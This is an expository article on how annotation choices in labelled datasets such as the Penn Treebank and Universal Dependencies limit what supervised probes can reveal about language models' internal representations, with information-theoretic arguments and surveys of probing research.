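# Annotation bias in linguistic probing: how labelled data limit what supervised probes can find

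## How supervised probes work and where their labels come from

Probing tests what linguistic information a neural language model holds in its internal numbers. A researcher starts with text in which people have already labelled some property, such as which words are nouns and which are verbs. The researcher runs the text through the model and trains a small classifier, called a supervised probe, to predict the labels from the model's numbers alone. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training data, the researcher concludes that the numbers carry information about that property.

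Supervised probing needs text labelled by people who have settled on a definition of every category they mark. Annotation bias here is the influence of those people's choices on the probe's result. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, remarked that researchers had hardly studied how the size and composition of the labelled dataset affect the result.

### Representations and layers

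Most current language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. The training algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Nobody has to label anything, because the right answers are already in the text.

Nearly all of these models are Transformers, which process text in a series of stages called layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of numbers. At every layer, the model computes a new vector for the token by blending in information from the surrounding words, giving more weight to those that matter more to the prediction. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it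 computes 96 successive vectors for each token. The vector at a given layer is called the token's representation at that layer.

Grammatical labels usually belong to whole words, so a researcher has to combine the vectors of a word's fragments. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, average them. Older word embeddings avoided the problem by storing one fixed vector per word, but this gave "bank" the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about money.

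### Building a probe

Belinkov's notation distinguishes the model from the probe. The original model is a function $f: x \mapsto \hat{y}$, trained on an original dataset $D_O = \{x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\}$. For a language model, $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the next word. The representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe is a second function, $g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$, which predicts a linguistic property $z$ from that representation. It has its own dataset, the probing dataset $D_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$, in which $z$ is the gold label, the answer treated as correct.

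To probe for word classes, a researcher freezes the parameters of $f$ and feeds it a labelled sentence such as "The dog barked". The chosen layer produces three vectors, one for each word, which the researcher pairs with the labels determiner, noun and verb. After doing the same for thousands of other sentences, the researcher trains $g$ on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The score is the share of held-out vectors that $g$ labels correctly. Many studies repeat the experiment at each layer to see where the property is easiest to recover.

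Belinkov writes the score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$. Changing any of the four arguments can change the score, though discussion of results tends to treat it as a fact about $f$. The dataset $D_O$ is a vast body of mostly raw text, while the dataset $D_P$ may contain a few hundred thousand words, each labelled by a person or a program.

The probe $g$ is usually a linear classifier. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the formula as logits $= Wh + b$, where $h$ is the representation. The matrix $W$ has one row for each label, $b$ adds a constant to each label's score, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. This divides the space of vectors into regions with flat boundaries, one per label. If two vectors fall in the noun region, so does every point on the straight line between them. High accuracy from a linear classifier therefore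 implies that the model's vectors for nouns already lie together. Training the probe amounts to estimating the mutual information $I(z; h)$, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label.

Other properties need other outputs. To study sentence structure, Chen and Chin use a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance

$$d(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2$$

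between two words comes close to the number of steps separating them in the sentence's annotated tree. They fitted one at each layer of 13 recent models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The gold distances came from an English treebank annotated under Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme designed to serve many languages.

### The first probing studies

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers on word embeddings. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, was dissatisfied with how researchers compared embeddings. They mostly tested whether similar words had similar vectors, and mostly in English. Otherwise they plugged the vectors into a larger system such as a parser, but a better parser revealed little about what the vectors had contributed. Köhn instead trained linear classifiers to predict up to seven properties of a word, such as its part of speech, case and tense,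 from its vector alone. He did this in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish, hoping to learn how the embedding space was organised. He said he concentrated on syntax partly because the data already existed in several languages.

The second paper, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), took its labels from Freebase, a public database of facts, rather than from linguists. It tested whether vectors that capture loose similarities (Italy is more like Spain than like Germany) also encode the hard facts one would look up. Gupta and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict Freebase entries for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. The model predicted latitude and longitude well. It also predicted telephone calling codes well, because they follow geography, but it did worse than a trivial guess on countries' numeric ISO codes, which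 run roughly in alphabetical order. The study in effect tested whatever attributes Freebase's contributors had chosen to record.

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups applied the idea to larger systems. Shi, Padhi and Knight examined what kind of syntactic information, and how much of it, a translation network had learned without being given any explicit grammar. Ettinger, Adi, Conneau and their respective colleagues studied sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as a single vector. According to Belinkov, they all complained that these vectors worked well in applications but that little was known about their content, and they wanted to measure simple properties more finely than an application score could. Conneau's group, for example, reasoned that if a classifier can predict a sentence's tense from its vector, the network must be storing tense in a readable form. Hupkes and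 colleagues aimed more broadly to explain how a network arrives at its behaviour.

In 2018, Google released BERT, a Transformer that learned by filling in hidden words. It was freely available and soon attracted so many studies that the work became known as "BERTology". According to Millière's survey, probes recovered parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and which expressions refer to the same thing. Researchers continued to use probes after they moved on from BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, covers 147 studies that use probing.

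### What to compare a score with

Belinkov points out that nobody can say whether a probe accuracy of 87.8 per cent is high or low without something to compare it with.

The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. In the city data of Gupta and colleagues, it is 97 per cent for yes-or-no facts, because many of these are facts like "lies in this particular county", which are false of almost every city. A probe that scored 87.8 there would do worse than one that ignored the vectors. On a task with dozens of labels, where the most common covers perhaps a fifth of the words, 87.8 would be a large gain. Gupta and colleagues' own probe reached 99 per cent on cities. On countries it reached 90 per cent against a baseline of 86, but the improvement is clearer in the F-score, which gives more weight to finding the rare positive cases. The baseline's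 F-score is 0.13 and the probe's is 0.51.

Beating a majority baseline shows only that the vectors contain something useful. Researchers also train the same probe on static word embeddings, to find out whether the model's handling of context adds anything, and on a copy of the network with randomised parameters, to find out whether its training does. Several of the studies that Belinkov reviews found that a probe could extract a good deal from the random copy, presumably because different words still get different vectors, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which vectors belong to nouns. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, check for this memorisation directly.

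Studies also compare a probe's score with an upper limit. Köhn's embeddings had a single vector for "put", so his probe had to assign the word the same tense in "they put it away yesterday" and "they put it away every night". He estimated the ceiling by giving each word its most frequent label in the training data, and the better embeddings came close to it. Other studies take the ceiling from human performance, the best published result, or a dedicated model that learns the task from raw text.

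### From raw text to gold labels

All these comparisons take the gold labels as given. The labelling process is easiest to follow in the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English that a team at the University of Pennsylvania began annotating in 1989. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) explain their decisions at length and print one sentence at several stages of annotation. The sentence begins "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers".

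The team first had to choose what kind of structure to record. It did not want to favour a particular grammatical theory, but it needed some notation and settled on word-class tags plus nested brackets around phrases. This choice determines what $z$ can be in a later probe. Tags require a classifier over single words, while trees require something like the structural probe.

The Penn team next chose a tag set. The older Brown Corpus distinguished 87 simple tags, and one of its successors had 197. The team wanted data for statistical methods, which struggle with rare categories, so it cut the list to 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. It put prepositions and subordinating conjunctions into a single category, IN. A linear probe has one row of $W$ for each tag, so a probe trained on these tags has a single output class for "after" in both "after lunch" and "after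 she left". The 17 word classes of UD separate the two uses. English UD treebanks carry both sets of tags on the same words, but according to Universal Dependencies' *UD for English*, there is no simple mapping between them. Marcus and colleagues pointed out that users could recover the lost distinction from the syntactic brackets, since a conjunction precedes a clause, but someone building a probe has to think of doing this.

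A program then made a first pass over the sentence, tagging "Battle-tested" as a proper noun, "buck" as a base form and "up" as a preposition. A human annotator changed these to an adjective, a present-tense verb and a particle. The last change depends on a written guideline that separates "run up a hill" from "run up a bill". The guideline affects the probe through the tag, which determines the side of the boundary on which $g$ has to place the language model's vector for "up". The vector itself is the same whichever tag the annotator picks.

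Annotators do not always agree. In an early trial, four people with graduate training in linguistics tagged some texts from scratch and corrected a program's output on others. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2 per cent of words when tagging by hand and on 4.1 per cent when correcting. Agreement may have improved partly because they started with the same machine suggestions, though the corrected texts were also closer to a carefully checked benchmark. One text caused a disproportionate share of the remaining disagreement because it was full of a symbol standing in for chemical and other formulas. The guidelines did not mention the symbol, so each annotator improvised a way to tag it.

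Annotators who were unsure about a word could give it two tags, such as adjective and participle, and a researcher who wants one label per word must then choose between them. The project also stopped requiring distinctions that annotators could not draw consistently, such as the one between phrases a verb requires and optional additions. A probe trained on the brackets therefore has no complete set of labels for that distinction. Proofreaders later went through more than a million words of parsed text at about 4,000 words an hour, which let them catch gross errors but left no time to reconsider the attachment of every prepositional phrase. If an error remains in the test data, a probe that labels the word correctly is marked wrong.

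The released corpus drops the program's rejected tags, so users see the final tags but little evidence of how they were chosen. Users also get only the annotation layers that somebody paid for. Köhn took his manually annotated English from the Penn Treebank, in a version that another program had converted to dependencies. That version had no annotation of case, gender, number or tense, so his study omits English from those four parts.

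The labels in the treebank behind Chen and Chin's probes also come from both software and people. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT*, the treebank holds 254,820 words from weblogs, emails, reviews and other web sources. Software converted existing trees into dependencies, and people then corrected them by hand, in most cases one person per sentence. People first tagged the word classes by hand in another style, and software then converted those tags, with some manual correction. Software also assigned the dictionary forms. Silveira and colleagues (2014) report in *A Gold Standard Dependency Corpus for English* that they revised and extended the annotation rules in response to the difficulties annotators met. The maintainers still accept corrections, so probes trained on different releases can have different gold labels for the same word.

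## Why a probe cannot report a category its labels lack

The labels in any release of a treebank fix the answers that a probe can give. Belinkov discusses this in his review under the heading "Properties must be pre-defined". The existing datasets often cover only English and certain kinds of label. Researchers also have to guess beforehand which properties matter for the model's own task, and the guess can bias their conclusions. Belinkov thinks that probing classifiers are so far useful mainly to people who already have expectations about what they will find.

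No supervised probe, however large, can report a category its labels lack. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021), a critical essay on the search for syntax in language models, specifies that a probe's output comes from a finite set of labels. If the set contains only noun, verb and adjective, the probe assigns every vector to one of the three, even if the model's vectors fall into seven distinct groups. More layers in the probe or more training sentences may help it choose among the three labels, but they cannot add a fourth.

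### The entropy of the labels as a ceiling

The labels also cap the amount of information that a probe can measure. Information theory expresses uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy of the labels,

$$\mathrm{H}(z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

is the uncertainty about a word's label before anyone looks at its vector, with $p(z)$ standing for the share of words that have label $z$. In these terms, the mutual information is

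$$I(z;h) = \mathrm{H}(z) - \mathrm{H}(z \mid h).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector is known. It cannot be negative, so $I(z;h) \le \mathrm{H}(z)$. This upper bound depends only on how often annotators used each label, so a better language model cannot raise it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, estimated these quantities for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using labels from UD treebanks. Their English data had 16 parts of speech. If all 16 were equally common, the entropy would be $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, but some are much rarer than others, so the entropy was 3.61 bits. Given BERT's vectors, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained, so the probe measured about 3.38 of the 3.61 bits available. For the 48 English dependency labels, the entropy was 4.48 bits and the remaining uncertainty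 was 0.45. BERT computes 768 numbers for each word, which presumably encode a great deal besides word class, but an experiment with these part-of-speech tags can measure at most 3.61 bits of what they encode.

A real probe usually underestimates the mutual information. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind $\mathrm{H}(z \mid h)$, so Pimentel and colleagues substitute the probe's cross-entropy. This is the average, over held-out words, of $-\log_2 q(z \mid h)$, where $q$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Any error in the probe's probabilities raises the cross-entropy, so apart from sampling error, the estimate of mutual information cannot be too high. They therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex. They trained 50 networks for each of their own estimates and kept the best.

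### An example with number words

To see how much a probe can miss, suppose a model represents 100 number words, 50 for small numbers and 50 for large ones. The small-number words are 30 cardinals, such as "three", and 20 ordinals, such as "third". The large-number words are all cardinals. The model encodes only size, so all the small-number words share one vector and all the large-number words share another.

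| | Cardinals | Ordinals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Large numbers | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The annotation scheme distinguishes cardinals from ordinals and has no label for size. The probe predicts "cardinal" for the large-number vector and is always right. It also predicts "cardinal" for the small-number vector, because that is right for 30 words out of 50. If the test words have the same proportions as the training words, the probe scores 80 per cent, the same as the majority baseline. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model had learned nothing of interest about these words.

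With 80 cardinals and 20 ordinals, the label entropy is 0.722 bits. The large-number vector leaves no uncertainty about the label, and the small-number vector leaves 0.971 bits, the entropy of a 60/40 split. Since the words divide evenly by size, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.485 bits, so the probe measures $0.722 - 0.485 \approx 0.24$ bits. Yet the model encodes size perfectly, and the even split means that size carries one full bit. A probe trained on the labels "small" and "large" would score 100 per cent and measure the full bit.

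The cardinal/ordinal probe measures 0.24 bits only because the vocabulary has no large ordinals. If each half had ten ordinals, the probe would measure zero bits. A researcher might well mistake the 0.24 bits for a faint trace of the cardinal/ordinal distinction, which this model does not represent.

A researcher could find the missing category from the probe's output. The probe gives "cardinal" a probability of 60 per cent for some words and 100 per cent for others. The researcher could sort the words by this probability and notice that the two groups are small and large numbers, a grouping that researchers have also observed in real representations. But they would have to supply the category themselves, because the probe has no output for it, and they would have no reason to look for it if they saw only a table of accuracies.

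### When two schemes carry the same information

The invented model gives "three" and "third" the same vector. Real models practically never do this, and the difference has a surprising consequence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT computes a unique vector for every word in every sentence. This is a mild assumption, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences. It means that someone could in principle work back from the vectors to the exact sentence $s$. They then apply the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that no computation on a piece of data can add information about something else:

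$$I(z;s) \ge I(z;\mathrm{BERT}(s)) \ge I(z;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(s))) = I(z;s).$$

The first and last quantities are equal, so everything between them must be equal too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about any label as the raw sentence does.

Annotators, like BERT, work from the sentence. If the text determines every label under an annotation scheme, a perfect probe with unlimited data could recover that scheme from BERT's vectors. It could also recover any rival scheme whose labels the text determines, so it is hard to learn from probes which scheme a model has adopted.

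The same inequality works on the labels. Suppose that a program $\varphi$ converts any annotation $z$ from one scheme into another, and that a second program converts it back without error. Then

$$I(z;h) \ge I(\varphi(z);h) \ge I(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(z));h) = I(z;h).$$

If two annotation schemes can each be converted into the other, any model's representations carry equal information about both. If the conversion works in only one direction, the representations may carry less information about the converted labels than about the originals, but never more. For example, a program can merge UD's tags for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions into one, as the Penn Treebank did, but it cannot separate them again from the merged tag alone.

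Few pairs of schemes convert perfectly, but UD converts almost perfectly to and from Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant that makes function words such as prepositions the heads of their phrases. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", UD attaches "room" to "chased" and "from" to "room", while SUD attaches "from" to "chased" and "room" to "from". Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018), in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, designed SUD to hold the same information as UD in another form, and tested this by converting 122 UD treebanks into SUD and back. In the median treebank, 98.8 per cent of words had their original heads after the round trip, and 94.1 per cent had both their original heads and relation labels. Every word had its original head in two treebanks, for Warlpiri and Telugu, but only 85.0 per cent did in a Yoruba treebank.

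Much of the loss arose where a treebank paired a relation with an unexpected word class, so the conversion rules could not recover the original label. The test can also miss errors, because a link that both programs wrongly leave unchanged still matches the original. The SUD project's website says the conversion loses no information in most cases, which seems fair.

The equality holds for whole annotated sentences, not for each word on its own. To find the SUD head of "from", a program has to look up the UD head of "room". A probe that predicts a word's head from that word's vector alone therefore has a different task under each scheme, and the proof does not guarantee that the vector contains equal information for both.

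Kulmizev and Nivre warn that conversion between linguistic theories is usually heuristic and loses information, so the resulting representations are not strictly comparable. They are referring to theories that differ more than UD and SUD do, such as phrase-structure theories, which group words into nested phrases, and dependency theories, which link words directly. *Bird's Eye* (2021), which estimates how much information word vectors hold about entire linguistic graphs, notes that different schemes can have different entropies, so the same number of bits can mean different things. For example, three bits would be 83 per cent of the label entropy for Pimentel and colleagues' English parts of speech, but 67 per cent for their English dependency labels. *Bird's Eye* therefore estimates a lower and an upper bound to help interpret each figure.

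### What a preference for one scheme measures

Probe scores can still differ between schemes that carry nearly the same information. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) reports such a difference between UD and SUD. Given that similarity, the more likely explanation is that this particular probe, with this much training data, can extract one scheme more easily than the other.

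This can happen with the structural probe, which fits its matrix $B$ to distances in the annotated tree. "Chased" and "room" are one step apart under UD and two steps apart under SUD. The model's vectors are the same in both cases, but the probe has to fit them to different distances, and a matrix that fits one set may fit the other badly. The structural probe cannot convert one tree into the other, although a program given the UD tree could produce the SUD tree almost at once.

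Pimentel and colleagues suggested that future work study ease of extraction instead of the amount of information. They did not define ease, and they warned against measuring it by the number of layers in a probe, because even a network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. A 2021 follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, proposed measuring what an agent with prior beliefs can learn from a limited dataset. This quantity does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a computation that only rearranges information can increase it, which is desirable in a measure of ease.

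Many researchers have used linear probes to judge how easily a property can be extracted from a representation. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, call the association between linearity and ease of extraction spurious. They treat a representation and a probe as a single model and calculate its evidence, the probability that the pair would generate the observed labels, averaged over the probe's possible settings. This probability is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or if it is so flexible that it could have fitted many other labellings equally well. Across 28 tasks, the best choice of probe varied with both the task and the representation. On some tasks about word forms and grammar, fastText, which stores one fixed vector per word, scored higher than BERT on this measure.

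The choice of score matters too. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a simple parser trained on the same kind of representation. One common score, UUAS, counts how many links of the gold tree a method recovers, ignoring their direction. Another, DSpr, measures how well the predicted distances between words correlate with the gold distances. The parser found more syntax in BERT than the structural probe did when scored by UUAS, as expected, since the parser had learned to recover trees and the probe distances. The paper tentatively recommends UUAS but states that there is no prior reason to prefer either score.

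"BERT prefers UD" therefore means only that a certain probe recovers UD trees from BERT more accurately than SUD trees, as measured by a certain score. This result can still be useful because, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, a simple probe may show whether information is in a form that other systems using the vectors could easily exploit. But the result gives no reason to think that UD is the better account of syntax.

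### From a recovered scheme to a correct one

Some researchers do want to draw conclusions about language. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, uses linguistic theory as a source of probing data and also offers language models as evidence for linguistic theories. Both aims are reasonable, but combining them carelessly produces a circular argument:

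1. Linguists devise a scheme, and annotators label a corpus with it.
2. A probe trained on those labels predicts the labels of new sentences accurately.
3. The model has therefore learned the categories of the scheme.
4. The scheme is therefore a correct description of the language.

Kulmizev and colleagues warn against conflating "theory-driven annotation" with "scientific fact". They observe that many studies train and evaluate probes on UD without mentioning that it makes theoretical assumptions, which not every linguist accepts. Kulmizev and Nivre make the same point in a section titled "Syntactic Representations are not Linguistic Data". Sentences are data, and so are people's judgements about them. That readers can take "old men and women" in two ways is good evidence that sentences have some hierarchical structure. But nobody can observe whether "from" or "room" is the head of "from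 the room", because that depends on the analysis. When a study relies on one such analysis, its conclusions about syntax hold only if the analysis is right.

The argument fails at the move from the third statement to the fourth. Accurate prediction of UD trees shows that the vectors contain enough information to reconstruct them. By the equal-information argument, the vectors also contain nearly enough to reconstruct SUD trees and any other annotation that a program could derive from UD trees. In UD, "from" depends on "room", and SUD reverses that dependency. If recovering a scheme's trees showed that the scheme was correct, both of these analyses would be correct. Kulmizev and Nivre ask whether a high score on a treebank means that the model encodes those particular trees, or whether a probe could decode other plausible structures just as well.

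The third statement does not follow securely from the second either, because the probe may have learned the categories from its training labels, as Millière also warns. Pimentel and colleagues had called the distinction between learning the task and finding the information in the representation a false dichotomy, because the two are the same in terms of mutual information. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction is also valid in information theory. They also showed that Pimentel and colleagues' control method has the same error as the earlier control tasks, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of probe.

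A finding by Sinha and colleagues, cited by Kulmizev and Nivre, lends the worry some support. They pretrained language models on sentences with scrambled word order, and a popular probe still recovered dependency trees from the models' representations with considerable accuracy. A model can also encode a structure without using it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntactic probe results with language models' performance on targeted grammar tests and found that the probe results did not explain the performance. On difficult cases of subject-verb agreement and of displaced phrases, the probe and test results disagreed about 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models.

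Controls and interventions can address these problems, at least in part, but they cannot establish that a scheme is correct. If an experiment proved that a model computed UD trees and relied on them for every prediction, it would show something about that model's grammar, but a linguist could still hold that English works differently. Li accepts part of this point, writing that probing experiments provide no information about how humans process language.

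### A test with false categories

Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, tested what would happen if a linguist proposed a distinction that does not exist. They collected 500 English sentences, 100 for each of five clause types, such as passives and clauses with two objects. They judged all the sentences of each type to be instances of a single construction. They averaged each sentence's vectors from the last two layers of Pythia 1.4b, an openly available language model, and used a clustering algorithm to split each set of 100 into two groups. Then they trained a logistic regression to tell the groups apart, as if a linguist had claimed that they were separate constructions.

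The classifier reached F-scores between 0.93 and 0.99 on these invented distinctions and between 0.79 and 0.93 on the five real constructions. The results were similar when Dunn and Eida subtracted the vector of a scrambled version of each sentence to reduce the influence of vocabulary and topic. One group contained "You can change the color of a control" and the other contained "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas". Dunn and Eida considered whether the model had found a real distinction that linguists had overlooked, but they could see no grammatical difference between the groups.

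The high scores are less surprising given that k-means separates two groups of vectors by a flat boundary and logistic regression searches for a flat boundary in the same space. The probe might well fail on a distinction that a linguist invented without seeing the vectors, so the experiment does not show that probing would confirm every false hypothesis. It does show that a classifier can recover a grouping with no apparent linguistic basis, which makes recovery alone poor evidence that a category is real. Dunn and Eida conclude that linguists should not yet take probing experiments as evidence for a particular analysis.

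### What a fixed scheme can still test

Researchers can still reasonably choose categories in advance. Scientists usually state a hypothesis before they test it, and "this layer distinguishes nouns from verbs" is a good hypothesis. Immer and colleagues note that their way of choosing a representation and probe amounts to a standard statistical test between hypotheses. Kulmizev and Nivre would prefer methods that assume no particular scheme, other things being equal. But they say that giving up schemes altogether would limit the methods researchers can use, and that scheme-dependent studies can produce valuable results if interpreted critically.

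It helps if a study includes a rival hypothesis. Li's thesis tests construction grammar's claim that sentence patterns have meanings of their own. In "Bob cut Joe the bread", the pattern is supposed to convey that somebody receives something, even though "cut" normally has no such meaning. Other theories attribute this meaning to the verb. Li adapted a psychological experiment in which people sort sentences that combine four verbs with four constructions. The models' vectors could have grouped the sentences by verb or by construction, so the choice of sentences did not determine the result. Li reports that the vectors, like people's sorting, reflect the constructions.

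Testing a probe on a grammatical phenomenon it was not trained on gives better evidence than an ordinary held-out score, because the probe can fail: labels for one phenomenon do not determine how it will do on another. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and tested them on other datasets and other phenomena. Removing the results for matching phenomena reduced the share of successful probes by an average of 4.06 per cent at the critical region of the sentence and 2.20 per cent at its final region. Most of the probes' success should have disappeared if they had learned only the peculiarities of one phenomenon. They had learned some of these peculiarities, since accuracy was higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by averages of 14.0 and 6.64 per cent respectively.

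Scores also vary with the property. In a regression over 1,577 observations, *The Grammar of Transformers* associates parts of speech and agreement with higher accuracy, and argument structure and negation with lower accuracy. So a researcher who picks a property cannot count on a high score. Dunn and Eida complain that researchers who study constructions take a successful probe to show that the model has learned the construction, and a failed probe to show that the model is deficient. Neither result can then count against the linguist's analysis. To test the analysis as well as the model, researchers would have to say beforehand what result would count against the analysis.

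Comparisons between models or layers need much weaker assumptions. Belinkov finds absolute claims about the quality of a representation hard to justify, but thinks that better controls allow relative ones. If two representations $h_1$ and $h_2$ share a label set, the label entropy cancels out:

$$I(z;h_1) - I(z;h_2) = \mathrm{H}(z \mid h_2) - \mathrm{H}(z \mid h_1).$$

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText. For English dependency labels, they extracted 0.55 bits more from BERT. For parts of speech, the difference in English was only 0.16 bits, and BERT was ahead in just five of the eleven languages. These comparisons are meaningful whether or not UD's labels are the right ones for describing English, but they need reliable estimates. In theory BERT cannot hold less information than fastText's fixed vectors, yet several of the estimated differences were negative, which Pimentel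 and colleagues attribute to limited training data. Belinkov also notes that the ranking of two representations often stays the same when the probe changes but can reverse under a different measure, such as the gap between accuracy on the real labels and on random ones.

Changing the labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model encodes only whether each of the 100 number words is a cardinal or an ordinal. On the cardinal/ordinal labels, it scores 100 per cent and the model that encodes size scores 80. On size labels, it scores 70 per cent and the other model scores 100.

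## Surveys of which properties and languages have been probed

A change of labels can reverse the ranking of two models, so it matters which labels researchers have used. Two systematic reviews give counts. *The Grammar of Transformers*, by Nora Graichen, Iria de-Dios-Flores and Gemma Boleda, covers 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of Transformers, collected up to 31 July 2025, with 3,074 individual results. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, by López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), covers 160 articles published between 2018 and October 2024. It includes meaning and word forms as well as syntax, but only work that examines a model's internal representations.

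### How the reviewers found and coded the articles

Graichen and her co-authors searched Google Scholar for terms such as "syntactic knowledge" together with "transformer". They also took 263 references from six earlier reviews and followed citations from there. This gave them 636 candidates. They dropped articles without experiments on syntax, studies of other architectures or of translation systems, and theses and blog posts, which left 337.

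The reviewers recorded the models, languages, methods and phenomena in each article. They merged the articles' own terms for phenomena into 11 categories, such as "agreement and feature-checking" and "binding and coreference". They used two AI tools, NotebookLM and ChatGPT, for some of the extraction, and checked every entry for phenomena by hand. For methods and test materials, they checked a random sample of 50 articles and rated the entries 93 and 97 per cent accurate respectively.

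The review by Graichen and colleagues has its own annotation scheme. They did not measure agreement between coders because they saw the task as copying stated facts. That is reasonable for recording a model's name, but less so for deciding what counts as syntax. For example, they count negation as a syntactic phenomenon, while the literature review behind the Holmes benchmark classifies it as reasoning.

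For the review by López-Otal and colleagues, two people judged from each title and abstract whether an article should be included. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers had already discarded articles with fewer than three citations and used Google Scholar's relevance ranking to choose among the rest, so a little-cited article on an unusual property was unlikely to be included.

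### The concentration on English, BERT and a few phenomena

English appears in 91 per cent of the articles in each review. It is the only language in 69 per cent of the articles that Graichen and colleagues collected and in 64 per cent (103 of 160) of those that López-Otal and colleagues collected. The similar figures are weaker confirmation than they would be from independent reviews, because the larger review drew on the studies listed in the smaller one's syntax section.

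After English the numbers fall steeply. These are some of López-Otal and colleagues' counts of articles per language:

| English | German | Russian | Finnish | Turkish | Chinese | Basque | Arabic | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

BERT has a similar lead among models. Graichen and colleagues give its share as 30 per cent of results, or 58 per cent with its variants, but these are percentages of 609 pairings of an article with a model, not of the 3,074 results. An article counts once for BERT even if it tests several sizes, so 30 per cent means about 183 articles, more than half of the 337. López-Otal and colleagues found BERT or a single-language version of it in 122 of their 160 articles, GPT-2 in 13, and Llama in none.

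Most of the syntactic research concerns parts of speech, agreement, word order, and dependency or phrase structure. Researchers have studied phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning much less, such as binding, which governs whom "himself" can refer to, and ellipsis, in which the speaker leaves out words the listener can supply. Sixty-two per cent of the articles test only one of the 11 categories.

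López-Otal and colleagues sorted the articles they surveyed by branch of linguistics, placing some in more than one. They found 113 on syntax, 82 on meaning, 38 on word forms, six on discourse and one that touches on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what speakers convey. Some of this imbalance may come from their search terms, which included "syntax", "semantic" and "morphology" but not "discourse" or "pragmatic". They found nothing on phonology, as expected for models that process text.

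Researchers also use different methods for different phenomena. Probing is the most common approach to parts of speech and to dependency and phrase structure. For negation and binding, researchers more often use behavioural tests, such as checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. These tests need suitable sentences but not a label for each word. The narrow coverage is therefore partly specific to probing, and probing studies alone provide little information about binding.

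Of the 147 studies that use probing, 85 per cent report recovering syntactic information, though Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that journals and conferences may favour positive results. They found no substantial difference in this success rate between phenomena, although behavioural tests show clear differences. They take this mismatch, like the one in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, as a warning against reading too much into a successful probe.

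### Do existing datasets explain the pattern?

One explanation, for which the reviewers offer some support, is that researchers probe what has already been labelled. López-Otal and colleagues observe that studies mostly cover many phenomena at once when a large existing dataset has annotations for them. They also found a line of work in which researchers treat standard language-processing tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging and recognising names, as if they were linguistic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues suggest that ready-made part-of-speech labels make ordinary text convenient, but not necessary, for probing.

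Li wanted to probe construction grammar but knew of no human-labelled dataset in any language that covered a wide range of constructions. An earlier group had used constructions that an algorithm extracted from text, but Li doubted that these were linguistically valid. Li therefore adapted a sorting experiment from psychology. The lack of labels changed the method and narrowed the range of constructions studied.

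Existing software has a similar influence. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) obtained labels such as the depth of a sentence's tree by running Stanford's Stanza library over its text. Such programs learn from treebanks, so they can apply a treebank's categories to texts that no linguist has annotated. Test sentences generated by a program also tend to cover less fine-grained properties than sentences written by hand, according to an earlier survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018).

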